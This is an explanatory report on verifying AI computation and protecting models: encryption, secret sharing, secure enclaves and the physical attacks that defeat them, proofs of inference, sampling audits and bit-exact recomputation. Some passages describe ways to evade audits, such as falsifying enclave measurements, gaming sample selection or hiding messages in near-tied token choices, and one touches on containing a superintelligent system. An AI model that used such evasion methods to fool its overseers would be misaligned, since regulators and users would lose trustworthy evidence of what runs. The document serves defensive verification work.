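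Das and colleagues found no system that had handled a model with more than 13 billion weights under full cryptographic protection, while some commercial models have more than a trillion. For a model with 70 billion weights, they project minutes to hours of computing and 18 to 58 GB of data movement per token. If all that data had to cross a fast 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the transfer alone would take 14 to 46 seconds per token.

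### Secret questions for a secret model

Homomorphic encryption suits an evaluator with secret questions and a developer with secret weights, because the developer can run its model on the encrypted questions without the weights leaving its computers.

This is already practical for a small model and a multiple-choice test, because the model only has to process each question and score the possible answers. At TurboFHE's speed, 1,000 questions of 128 tokens each would take one H100 about 26 hours. A test that requires the model to generate long solutions would take far longer.

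The developer could still run a safer model in the test than the one it sells. It can't read the questions, so it would have to use the safer model for all of them. To detect this, the evaluator could mix in harmless questions, put those harmless questions to the public service too, and compare the answers.

Evaluators also need to be careful when publishing decrypted CKKS results. In 2021, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that the small errors in these results can reveal the secret key. Evaluators can prevent this by rounding the results enough, or adding enough fresh noise, before publishing them.

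In 2024, a team at Microsoft Research presented TRUCE, a system for private tests of this kind that can use either enclaves or multiparty computation. The team found the overhead negligible with enclaves and manageable with multiparty computation. The outside tests of Google's Gemini in 2026 used an enclave.

### Pooling reports of misuse

AI developers could learn from one another's incident reports, but the reports may contain users' data or embarrass the company. If they only want totals, they could add them up using secret shares, which would take moments on ordinary computers. To find accounts that several of them have banned, they could use private set intersection, a protocol that shows two companies which entries their lists have in common and hides the rest.

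Both methods are in use outside AI. The Boston employers share out their payroll figures in this way for a study of pay gaps between men and women, and Google has used a form of private set intersection to warn people whose passwords have leaked. AI companies have taken a simpler approach. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities directly with one another.

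Cryptography can't solve the remaining problems. Companies have to agree on what counts as an incident, and one that wants to look safe can report zero. If only three companies take part, any two can add their counts together and subtract them from the total to learn the third's.

### Training on several hospitals' records

Training a model on shares would be even slower than running one. Hospitals can instead use federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the weight changes to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes, and the hospitals start the next round from the updated model.

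The changes can reveal something about individual patients, so the hospitals split them into shares, and the coordinator learns only the sum. This requires only addition, so it takes little computation. Google has used the same technique to train the software that suggests words on phone keyboards.

In 2021 Georgios Kaissis and colleagues, including Andrew Trask, presented PriMIA, which combined federated learning, secret sharing and differential privacy to train a model that detects pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. The model was thousands of times smaller than a leading language model.

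The secrecy also protects a careless or dishonest hospital. If one hospital has mislabelled its X-rays, its changes make the model worse, but the coordinator sees only the sum and can't tell which hospital is responsible.

### Weights that nobody can run alone

Secret sharing could also give several organisations joint control of a model. If a developer, a regulator and a university each held one share of the weights, the model would run only when all three took part. Any of them could stop it by refusing, and a thief would have to break into all three.

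Trask made an early proposal of this kind in a 2017 tutorial on encrypted deep learning. He trained a small neural network whose weights stayed encrypted throughout, so that whoever ran it couldn't steal it or read its predictions without the key. He suggested that people could control a superintelligent system by holding the key and decrypting only individual predictions. This would stop the system from acting through channels that its operators hadn't opened. It would not protect someone who followed bad advice in a decrypted prediction, and it would give great power to whoever held the key.

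PUMA shows that three parties can run a model on shares of its weights, but at five minutes per token, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. Giving each organisation some of the model's layers takes less computation, but Das and colleagues report that attackers have reconstructed users' inputs from the values that pass between layers. They also report attacks that recovered weights from schemes that only shuffle them.

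Besides speed, another obstacle is that someone has the complete weights before the split and could keep a copy, unless the three also train the model on shares. Organisations that only want to protect stored weights can encrypt the file and split the key, which adds almost no overhead. But they have to reassemble the key to run the model, and whoever controls the computer it runs on could then copy the weights.

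### The lattice results of November 2026

Practical homomorphic encryption mostly relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and doesn't use a key like 1,001. One such problem is to solve a large set of equations in which every result is slightly wrong. To save space and time, most schemes use structured lattices, in which a single row of numbers generates many equations. The length of that row is the degree, n.

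On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n raised to a multiple of log n, which grows much more slowly than an exponential. If the algorithm took exactly n^(log₂ n) steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas an algorithm taking 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

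The real algorithm needs far more computation at these sizes. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are two US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to attack even their smallest versions. For comparison, the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The panel expects the attack to improve and does not know whether improvements will threaten practical systems. On December 3, NIST (2026) stated that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

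These judgements leave open whether the attack threatens homomorphic encryption, which CIRG's assessment doesn't mention. According to CIRG, the attack's advantage grows with the degree, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a degree of only 256. TurboFHE's bootstrapping test and Cachemir use 65,536. The higher degree alone doesn't make them weak. Ryan (2026) points out in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack's success also depends heavily on other settings, such as the size of the errors. Specialists would have to estimate separately how much computation an attack on CKKS would take.

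Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, although CIRG mentions separate work that speeds up such attacks slightly. Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient to use. The risk matters most for data that must stay secret for a long time. An attacker could store encrypted hospital records now and decrypt them decades later, whereas test questions may be out of date within a year.

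Secret sharing doesn't depend on lattices or any other hard problem. But the parties usually send their shares over encrypted internet connections, and someone who recorded all the shares and later broke the encryption could add them together to recover the secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, so parties that share long-lived secrets have good reason to move their connections to those standards soon.

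## What do secure enclaves prove, and whom must their users trust?

A secure enclave lets a company run a language model on questions that the company can't read, with an overhead of a few percent. Homomorphic encryption serves the same purpose but is thousands of times slower. Enclaves are faster because they compute on unencrypted data inside the chip and encrypt it only when it leaves.

The chip also signs a statement identifying the software it loaded. To conclude anything more from that signature, a user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the software and everyone with physical access to the machine. In 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated enclaves from Intel and AMD with equipment costing between $50 and $1,000.

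### From isolated memory to a released key

Suppose a hospital wants a model on a cloud company's server to summarise patients' letters, and the cloud company must not read them.

The processor sets aside part of the server's memory and blocks the machine's main operating system from it. It encrypts everything it writes there with a key that never leaves the chip. Intel's older SGX technology protects single programs, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and enough memory for a language model.

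The chip then measures the software as it loads. It hashes each component together with the previous result:

- m1 = H(0, firmware)
- m2 = H(m1, operating system)
- m3 = H(m2, model server)

The last value, m3, is the measurement. If someone changes one byte of the operating system, m2 and m3 both change. A program that loads later can't restore the expected m3, because it would have to find a second input with the same hash.

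Next, the hospital sends a new random number. The software in the enclave creates a pair of keys, a public one for encrypting and a private one for decrypting. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the public key. It signs with a secret key of its own, which the manufacturer has certified. The hospital's software checks four things:

- The manufacturer certified the chip's key and has not revoked it.
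- The signature fits the report.
- The report contains the hospital's random number, so it isn't a recording of an earlier one.
- The measurement matches the approved software.

If all four checks succeed, the hospital encrypts the letters with the public key from the report, and only the enclave can decrypt them. The signed report has to include the public key. Otherwise the cloud company could forward a genuine report with its own public key and decrypt the letters.

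The hospital also needs to know which measurement to expect. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can calculate it. If the code is secret, the hospital can confirm that the provider's approved version is running but has to trust the provider about what that version does. The software usually loads the weights after start-up, so it has to hash them and have the chip sign that hash as well.

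### Enclaves on Nvidia's AI chips

Large language models need GPUs, and Nvidia added an enclave mode to its GPUs with the H100. The GPU signs its own report with its own key. Software in the processor's enclave checks this report, and the two chips then encrypt the data that passes between them. The GPU calculates at its normal speed, so most of the delay comes from encrypting these transfers. The delay is proportionally small because language models do a lot of calculation for each word of a prompt.

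Reported overheads for enclaves are below 7%. An operator with 100 GPUs would therefore need about seven more to run all its computations in enclaves, but at least 7,000 more to prove them all with FlashProve.

These low figures don't yet apply to the largest models. In 2025, the enclave mode could not span several GPUs in the way such models need. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links between GPUs. But according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, enclaves were still generally impractical in May 2026 for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

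### Audits inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test a secret model with secret questions and then tie the result to the model's later answers:

1. An enclave starts from public software and sends its report to the developer and the auditor.
2. Both check the report. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and test code.
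3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the hidden code from interfering with the rest of the software. It releases a single overall score.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the hash of the model and the hash of the test to that score. The statement goes into a public log.
5. When users later put questions to the model, another enclave loads the weights and refuses to continue if their hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the score.

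The last step links the certificate to the answer, a link that Garg and colleagues found missing from confidential audits. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court to prove that the model in control had passed its audit.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered general knowledge, summaries and toxic replies. Nitro has no GPU support, so the model ran on an ordinary processor, and the researchers had to compress its weights to 4 bits each.

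| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The audit cost about 48 times as much as the same work on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours instead of eight minutes. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because the team had to rent a machine twice as large, part of which Amazon reserves for software outside the enclave. Most of the remaining difference comes from doing without a GPU. FlashProve now proves a larger model's answers much faster than this audit ran, so enclaves are faster than proofs only when they include GPUs.

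Schnabl and colleagues estimated that GPUs with an enclave mode would reduce the overhead to about five times, but the Gemini tests suggest that this estimate was too high. Such GPUs would also remove the need to compress small models. The compressed model's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower than the original's. The prototype can prove that one model is a compressed version of the other, but the score it certifies is the compressed model's.

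### Private inference services

Most customers of AI services rely on a promise that the provider won't keep their prompts. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Dragos, an industrial security company, tested such promises from July to November 2026. Its team sent nearly two million prompts to popular services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, such as keys to empty Amazon accounts. If anyone used a link or credential, someone must have read the prompt.

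*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), Dragos's own account, reports that intruders were stealing prompts from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the intruders took every prompt that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Other secrets that Dragos had planted in its prompts turned up with resellers and a Chinese AI lab. Dragos also found that providers had ignored "zero data retention" settings, which are supposed to stop them from keeping prompts.

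OpenRouter passes its customers' requests on to many such providers. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had dropped three of them and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (individual model services), some only as a precaution. It now plans to run similar tests continuously. These tests can expose a leak only if the thief uses the bait, so a provider that passes may still be keeping prompts.

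Private inference is meant to give customers evidence, rather than only a promise, that the provider doesn't store their prompts. The provider runs the model in an enclave with software that doesn't store them, and the customer's device checks the measurement of that software before sending anything.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software that the servers run and lists its measurements in a public log, and a phone sends data only to servers whose software is in the log. Outsiders can therefore inspect the software, but Apple designs the phone, the chip and the server, so users depend on one company for all of the hardware.

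Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added enclaves to its Model Vault service on September 16, 2026, at no extra charge. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains that the service combines Intel or AMD enclaves with Nvidia GPUs. Cohere registers the expected measurements with Intel, whose service confirms that each machine matches them when it starts. A customer who relies on Intel's service trusts Intel both to make the chip and to check its report. Cohere plans to publish the software that runs the models. Until then, customers can verify that Cohere's approved version is running but can't examine what that software does with their data.

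According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI announced in November that it was testing private inference. A provider that can't read prompts can check them for misuse only with software that runs inside the enclave.

### Weights that open only on approved hardware

Enclaves can also protect a model from its customers. Some companies and governments want to run a leading model on their own servers, where, without an enclave, only a contract stops them from copying the weights. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released an open standard for this use of enclaves, the Weight Custody Manifest.

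The developer delivers the weights encrypted, with signed conditions on the hardware and software that may run them. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the customer's enclave then requests a random number from a key broker and returns a signed report containing it. If the report meets the conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that enclave can use it. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

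OPAQUE reports that it ran this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much less informative because it runs the broker and the customer's side in one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the logic of the standard but skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. A developer would have to test the exchange on the customer's machines before sending valuable weights.

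### The manufacturer, the firmware and the software

Everyone who relies on an enclave must trust whoever holds the manufacturer's keys. The holder of the key that certifies Intel's chips, for example, could certify an ordinary computer as an enclave. A government might order a manufacturer to do this, which is one reason rival states may refuse to rely on each other's chips.

Users also depend on firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine and manages the protected memory. Researchers keep finding flaws in it, and manufacturers release fixes. A report normally includes the firmware's version, so a verifier can reject versions with known flaws if it keeps its list of them up to date.

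The software that runs the model is the largest part and has recently caused the most trouble. In early November 2026, an intruder broke into NEAR AI, a private inference provider, through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs its models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder could have watched confidential requests on one server. The enclave worked as designed, since it had loaded the approved software, which contained the flaw.

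NEAR AI's code was public, and volunteers had read it. Miller writes that teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had noted in August that SGLang's control functions required no password, but had missed two other flaws that the intruder needed. At Venice, another private inference service, four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a weakness that could have let an insider read the model's answers. The only professional audit Miller knows of covered dstack, a component that NEAR AI and several of its competitors share.

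An enclave also provides no security if its operator switches the protection off. Phala, which offers only enclave-based services, was apparently one of the providers that OpenRouter dropped. Miller reports that the intruders reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and that an outside programmer had already warned of similar problems there.

### Physical attacks

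Better software can't help if someone attacks the hardware directly. In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on enclaves, all of which require physical access to the server. A fourth, DDRop, followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Enclaves affected | What the researchers achieved | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Read protected memory and got around attestation | About $50 |
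| WireTap | Intel SGX | Extracted a key that signs attestations | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted secret keys, including Intel attestation keys | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Read and changed protected memory, and falsified a measurement | Under $200 |

Battering RAM worked only on servers with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail and DDRop work on current servers. TEE.fail also showed that the stolen Intel keys undermine Nvidia's enclave mode, because a user relies on the processor's report to know that the GPU is protected.

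The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes the most serious result for auditors. After brief physical access to a server, an attacker who already controlled its other software could alter the measurement of a virtual machine. The attacker's own machine could then pass the remote check as if it ran the approved software. The attack works because Intel and AMD left out a check that the data in memory is the latest version, a compromise they made to protect the large memories of cloud servers.

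After the 2025 attacks, Intel and AMD said that their enclaves are not meant to withstand this kind of physical access, and Nvidia said that physical security at the data centre reduces the risk. This is a reasonable position for ordinary cloud services, since a criminal on the internet can't attach equipment to a server and a cloud company has a reputation to protect. It is a problem for Schnabl and colleagues, who wrote a few months before the attacks that memory encryption keeps physical attackers out. That claim no longer holds for Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which they named as alternative platforms for their audits.

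### When the machine's owner is under inspection

In AI governance, inspectors may distrust the machine's owner. Suppose a regulator requires a developer to serve only models that have passed a safety test, and accepts attestations as evidence. The developer owns the servers, employs the technicians and can work on a machine for months. It might extract a signing key for less than $1,000. It could then run any model and sign reports that name the approved one.

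A regulator checking a signature made with a stolen key would see nothing wrong because, as Pogorelec notes, a valid signature doesn't show whether the chip or a thief made it. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't have this weakness, because owning the machine doesn't help a developer prove a false claim.

Ansari reached a similar conclusion from a survey of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models. Commercial providers already use the technology behind 15 of them, but that readiness assumes a cooperative operator. Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

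Attestation still makes cheating harder for a company. To misreport which model is running, the company needs technicians willing to tamper with servers, and any of them could inform the regulator. Without attestation, a manager could do it with a single email. Attestation also guards against honest mistakes, such as installing the wrong version of a model, and against employees who can change the software but can't enter the data centre.

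The risks also depend on where the enclave is. A developer who hosts it could physically attack it to read the auditor's questions or falsify the score, and an auditor who hosts it could attack it to steal the weights. It is better to use a cloud company that neither side controls, though each side must then trust the company not to help the other.

Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes the score more reliable but the secrets less safe, because a thief needs to break into only one enclave to steal the weights. If each of three enclaves had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three gave a false score would be 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one was compromised would be about 14%.

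### Enclosures, open designs and new chips

The most direct remedy for physical attacks is a tamper-evident enclosure, a sealed case that records any attempt to open it. It could be fitted around existing servers. At the AViD workshop, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from changes in the hardware's physical properties. According to the organisers' report, such methods make a secret attack harder but may not stop a determined attacker.

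Data centre staff also have good reasons to open servers. While training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. An attack could pass for maintenance unless inspectors supervised repairs or the developer sent out the whole sealed unit each time a part failed.

Open chip designs would reduce the need to trust the manufacturer. Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots, a blockchain research company, argued at the workshop for open hardware that outsiders can inspect for weaknesses. A published design would let experts look for hidden access and for compromises like the one behind DDRop. They would still have to check that the factory had followed the design, for example by taking apart a random sample of chips. Adam Chlipala of MIT expects cheaper formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to rule out errors,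 to remove many flaws from hardware and software. Verification would help most with programs like SGLang, provided the proof also covered how the operator had configured them.

Other researchers want to design AI chips for inspection from the start. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, propose chips that produce reliable evidence about how developers make and use a model and can enforce limits on its use. In one such design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a separate processor, open to outside inspection, would monitor and control the AI chip, and an enclosure around both would disable them if someone broke in. The processor could stop the chip from joining a training run above an agreed size, whereas an attestation can only report what the chip loaded.

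"Flexible" means the rules can change through software updates, so governments wouldn't have to settle them before the chips left the factory. Whoever approves the updates would then have power over every chip, which could include switching it off. FlexHEG's designers therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve an update. The design still depends on an enclosure that its owner can't defeat, so it needs the same advances in tamper detection as today's servers.

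Ansari's scale gives five to ten years for any technology that still lacks key components, and Peigné and colleagues estimate six to ten years for chips built for verification. Both are judgements about research that has barely started, and AI tools may shorten the design work. But a manufacturer would still have to produce the chips, outside experts would need time to attack them, and data centres would keep using their existing chips for years after the first new ones arrived.

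## Why are proofs of AI computation expensive, and what makes checking cheaper?

Proofs of AI computation take a lot of computing power to produce because the prover has to redo the model's calculation in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips are poorly suited to, and commit to a huge number of intermediate results. One of the newest systems for large models still needs at least 41 times as much computing as running the model itself.

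An auditor can avoid most of this computation by asking for proofs of a small random sample of answers. An auditor who holds the weights can rerun the model instead, which takes even less computation than proofs.

### Where the prover's time goes

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, timed six proof systems, all older than FlashProve. Proving one layer of a language model with 7 billion weights took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. Proving one step of fine-tuning took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running the step.

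Part of the slowdown comes from the size of the numbers. Many proof systems use a finite field with numbers of about 256 bits, whereas the tensor cores in AI chips are circuits built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A chip that works on 32-bit pieces needs 64 small multiplications to multiply two 256-bit numbers, and then more work to bring the result back into the field's range. Until recently, provers did not use the tensor cores.

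The prover also needs every intermediate result, along with a record of every lookup, whereas a server that runs a model can discard most of a layer's results once the next layer has used them. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, the prover used 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, about 200 times the size of the model. The work fitted on an 80 GB chip only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

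The prover then commits to these results and later opens the commitments, which means showing that they match the values in the proof. The slowest task depends on the system and the length of the text. The table includes two systems, ZKTorch and Expander, that Xia and colleagues tested on a single block of a model.

| System | Computation | Largest cost | Share of proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
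| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning step, 64 tokens | Opening commitments | 47% |
| zkLLM | One layer, 1,024 tokens | Opening commitments | 36% |
| zkLLM | One layer, 2,048 tokens | Recalculating the model in the finite field | 44% |
| ZKTorch | One block | Making commitments | 56% |
| Expander | One block | Sum-checks | 80–85% |

Lookups took another 27–39% of VeriLoRA's time. Moving data between memory and processor took at most 8% in the team's measurements, but memory capacity was a stricter limit. A fine-tuning step with 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights did not fit on a 40 GB chip, but finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB one.

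Newer systems save time by using smaller numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a field of 31-bit numbers, each of which fits in a single machine word. The field's prime is just under 2³¹, and results that reach it wrap around, which could let a false result pass. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹, so a sum four times as long could wrap around. Sable therefore has to enforce limits on the size of the numbers at every step.

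On one GPU, Sable proves a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer version of the model. Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though a newer GPU probably accounts for part of the gain. A Sable proof also covers every token of a reply, including the random draws, while FlashProve by default checks one token per text.

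However, Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

### One-off costs, costs per token and costs for the verifier

A provider commits to its weights once per model, which took about 39 minutes with FlashProve. DeepProve, one of the systems that Xia and colleagues timed, took 295 to 460 seconds to prepare a model with only 0.27 billion weights, longer than it took to prove a 64-token text.

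Each proof then has to open the weights, which takes about the same time whatever the length of the text. For VeriLoRA with 7 billion weights, this took about 11.5 seconds for both 64 and 2,048 tokens. Opening the intermediate results took 6.2 seconds for the short text and 54.6 seconds for the long one. A provider can therefore spend less time per token by proving long texts, or several requests together, which is probably one reason FlashProve is much faster in batches.

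A model relates each token in a text to all the earlier ones, so this part of the work grows with the square of the text's length. In Sable, it makes up about half of the work at 16,384 tokens.

Verifiers do much less work than provers, but the work adds up for an auditor with many proofs to check. A 4,096-token Sable proof is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, so 1,000 of them would take more than five hours and 130 GiB of downloads. Designers can shift the burden between prover and verifier. When Xia and colleagues switched Expander to a hash-based commitment, proving time fell by a third and checking time by about 60%, but the proof became seven times as large. They also changed the finite field, so the new commitment may not explain all of the speedup.

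### What better hardware could do

Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 hardware designs for proofs. The designers report speed-ups of up to 2,756 times over software on an ordinary processor, but often for a single operation. If lookups take a third of the proving time, for example, even an infinitely fast lookup chip would cut that time by only a third. A system called Chimera made sum-checks almost eight times as fast, but whole proofs only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Only three of the 20 teams tested their designs on AI models, and all three used image-recognition networks.

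A custom chip could also be obsolete before it reaches the market. Within a few years, designers of proof systems have moved from 256-bit numbers to much smaller ones, and from one family of commitments to another. Xia and colleagues therefore favour programmable designs and the AI chips that providers already own. One team has used tensor cores to generate proofs 36 times as fast as ordinary GPU code does, but not yet for an AI model.

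For the near term, the review recommends using existing GPUs and better software. Next come number formats that the model and the proof can share, so that running the model also produces the intermediate results the proof needs, and then chips designed for both tasks. The review does not forecast a total speed-up. Even software changes need testing on the whole proof. Four changes that Xia and colleagues made to zkLLM reduced its total time only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds, because some of them slowed it down.

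### Checking a random sample

A provider can reduce the cost much further by proving only some of its answers. Suppose a share *f* of the answers came from the wrong model and an auditor checks *n* of them at random. Each check misses the fraud with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of catching at least one false answer is

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If 1% of the answers are false, an auditor needs 459 random checks for a 99% chance of finding at least one false answer. The auditor needs about 4,600 checks if 0.1% are false, and about 4.6 million if one in a million is false.

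The number of checks depends on the share of false answers and very little on the size of the service, so a provider with 10 million requests a day needs about as many proofs as one with 100,000.

At FlashProve's overhead of 72 times, proving 0.1% of requests adds about 7% to a provider's computing. A provider serving 10 million requests a day would produce 10,000 proofs daily, enough for a 99% chance of catching it if it falsifies 0.05% of its answers. If the auditor only needs the same chance of catching a provider that falsifies 1% of its answers, 459 proofs are enough, and the added computing falls to about 0.3%.

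### Committing before the draw

If the provider knows in advance which requests the auditor will pick, it can run the advertised model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. If it can change its records after the auditor picks, it can rerun a selected request on the advertised model and claim the new answer was the one it sent. The two sides can prevent both tricks by exchanging commitments as in the training design by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang. The auditor commits to a secret random number in the morning, the provider publishes a Merkle root of the day's requests and answers in the evening, and the auditor then reveals the number. The number and the root together determine which answers the provider has to prove.

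The sample must depend on the auditor's number as well as the root. If it depended on the root alone, the provider could keep altering an unimportant record to get new roots until the sample missed every false answer. With 1% false answers and 459 checks, about one root in 100 would produce such a sample.

The provider could still leave false answers out of the tree. Users can detect this by requesting an inclusion proof for the answer they received. When a company uses its own model internally, no outside user has a copy of the answer, so an auditor would need an independent record, such as one from the network taps proposed for training.

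A verifier can also sample parts of the computation behind a single answer. In Anchuri and colleagues' scheme, the provider commits to all the intermediate results of a run, and the verifier checks randomly chosen paths through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. But the verifier sees the weights along each checked path, and the guarantee depends on different models producing clearly different intermediate results.

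### When one answer matters

Sampling works well against a provider that replaces its model wholesale, because a cheaper model saves much money only if it answers many requests. But sampling is unlikely to catch a single false answer. If an insider at a bank's AI provider swapped the model for one loan application out of 10 million requests, the 10,000 daily proofs would have only a 0.1% chance of catching it.

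Someone who knows which answer matters can demand a proof of only that answer, as in South and colleagues' scheme for challenging answers. At Sable's price, the proof would cost a few cents. An auditor can also check risky requests, such as very large loans, more often than others. Neither helps with an answer that nobody thought was important.

### Why the same model gives different answers

The main alternative to a proof is recomputation, in which a checker with a copy of the weights runs the model on the same prompt and compares the results. This takes about as much computing as the original answer, so recomputing 0.1% of requests adds about 0.1% to the total computing, compared with 7% for proofs. But runs of the same model on the same prompt often give different results even when nobody has tampered with them.

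For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a model with 235 billion weights to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model always chose the highest-scoring token, so chance should have played no part, but it produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

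The differences start with rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. A tiny difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, and every later token is then generated from different text.

The order changes because a server batches several users' requests together, and its software divides up the sums in whatever way is fastest for that number of requests. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

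### What identical results cost

Thinking Machines rewrote the software so that it adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical, but the new software was slower. Producing 1,000 short answers with a smaller model took 55 seconds instead of 26. One improvement cut this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with the normal software. Matrix multiplication alone lost about 20% of its speed.

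Thinking Machines had not tried hard to make this software fast, and a company that assigns more engineers to it can make it faster. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes software of this kind for both training and inference. It calls the overall overhead "minimal" and the overhead for generating text "negligible".

A provider may not need special software at all. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran widely used inference programs without changing them, and got identical results down to the last bit whenever the conditions were the same. A provider would have to record five things:

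- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format it uses to serve them
- how it divides the model among chips
- the versions of its software
- the number of requests in the batch at each step

Only the last one changes from step to step, and it is a single whole number. The exceptions were certain programs for models with integer weights, in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

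The checker does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. In one test on part of a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program failed on some very short texts, where the GPU used undocumented Nvidia routines. It does not yet cover training or mixture-of-experts models.

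With sampling, this takes little computation. A checker who recomputes 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens has a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its work. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that about three server processors could do the arithmetic in a day. Imitating a GPU's rounding would require at least ten times as many processors.

Requiring an exact match also stops a dishonest provider from exploiting a checker's tolerance for small differences. With that tolerance, the provider can hide messages in its choice between nearly equal tokens, or add unreported work to a batch and blame the changed results on rounding.

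### Accepting small differences

Exact matching requires the provider to reveal its whole set-up. Customers who only want to check whether a hosting company serves the advertised model can use methods that tolerate rounding differences.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a fingerprint of the output of the model's last layer. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers in that output, because rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones. It then encodes their positions and values as a polynomial with 128 coefficients of two bytes each. With two more bytes for decoding, the fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for the layer's full output.

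The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer to its own copy of the model and compares the largest numbers. Because a model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text, the check can be up to 100 times faster than the original run.

In tests with thousands of answers from models of 8 to 70 billion weights, TOPLOC caught every change of model, every switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and every altered prompt, including one with a hidden instruction to praise tacos. It raised no false alarms, even when the provider and the checker used different GPUs. It was less reliable at distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit numbers, which matters because providers can save money by using 8-bit ones.

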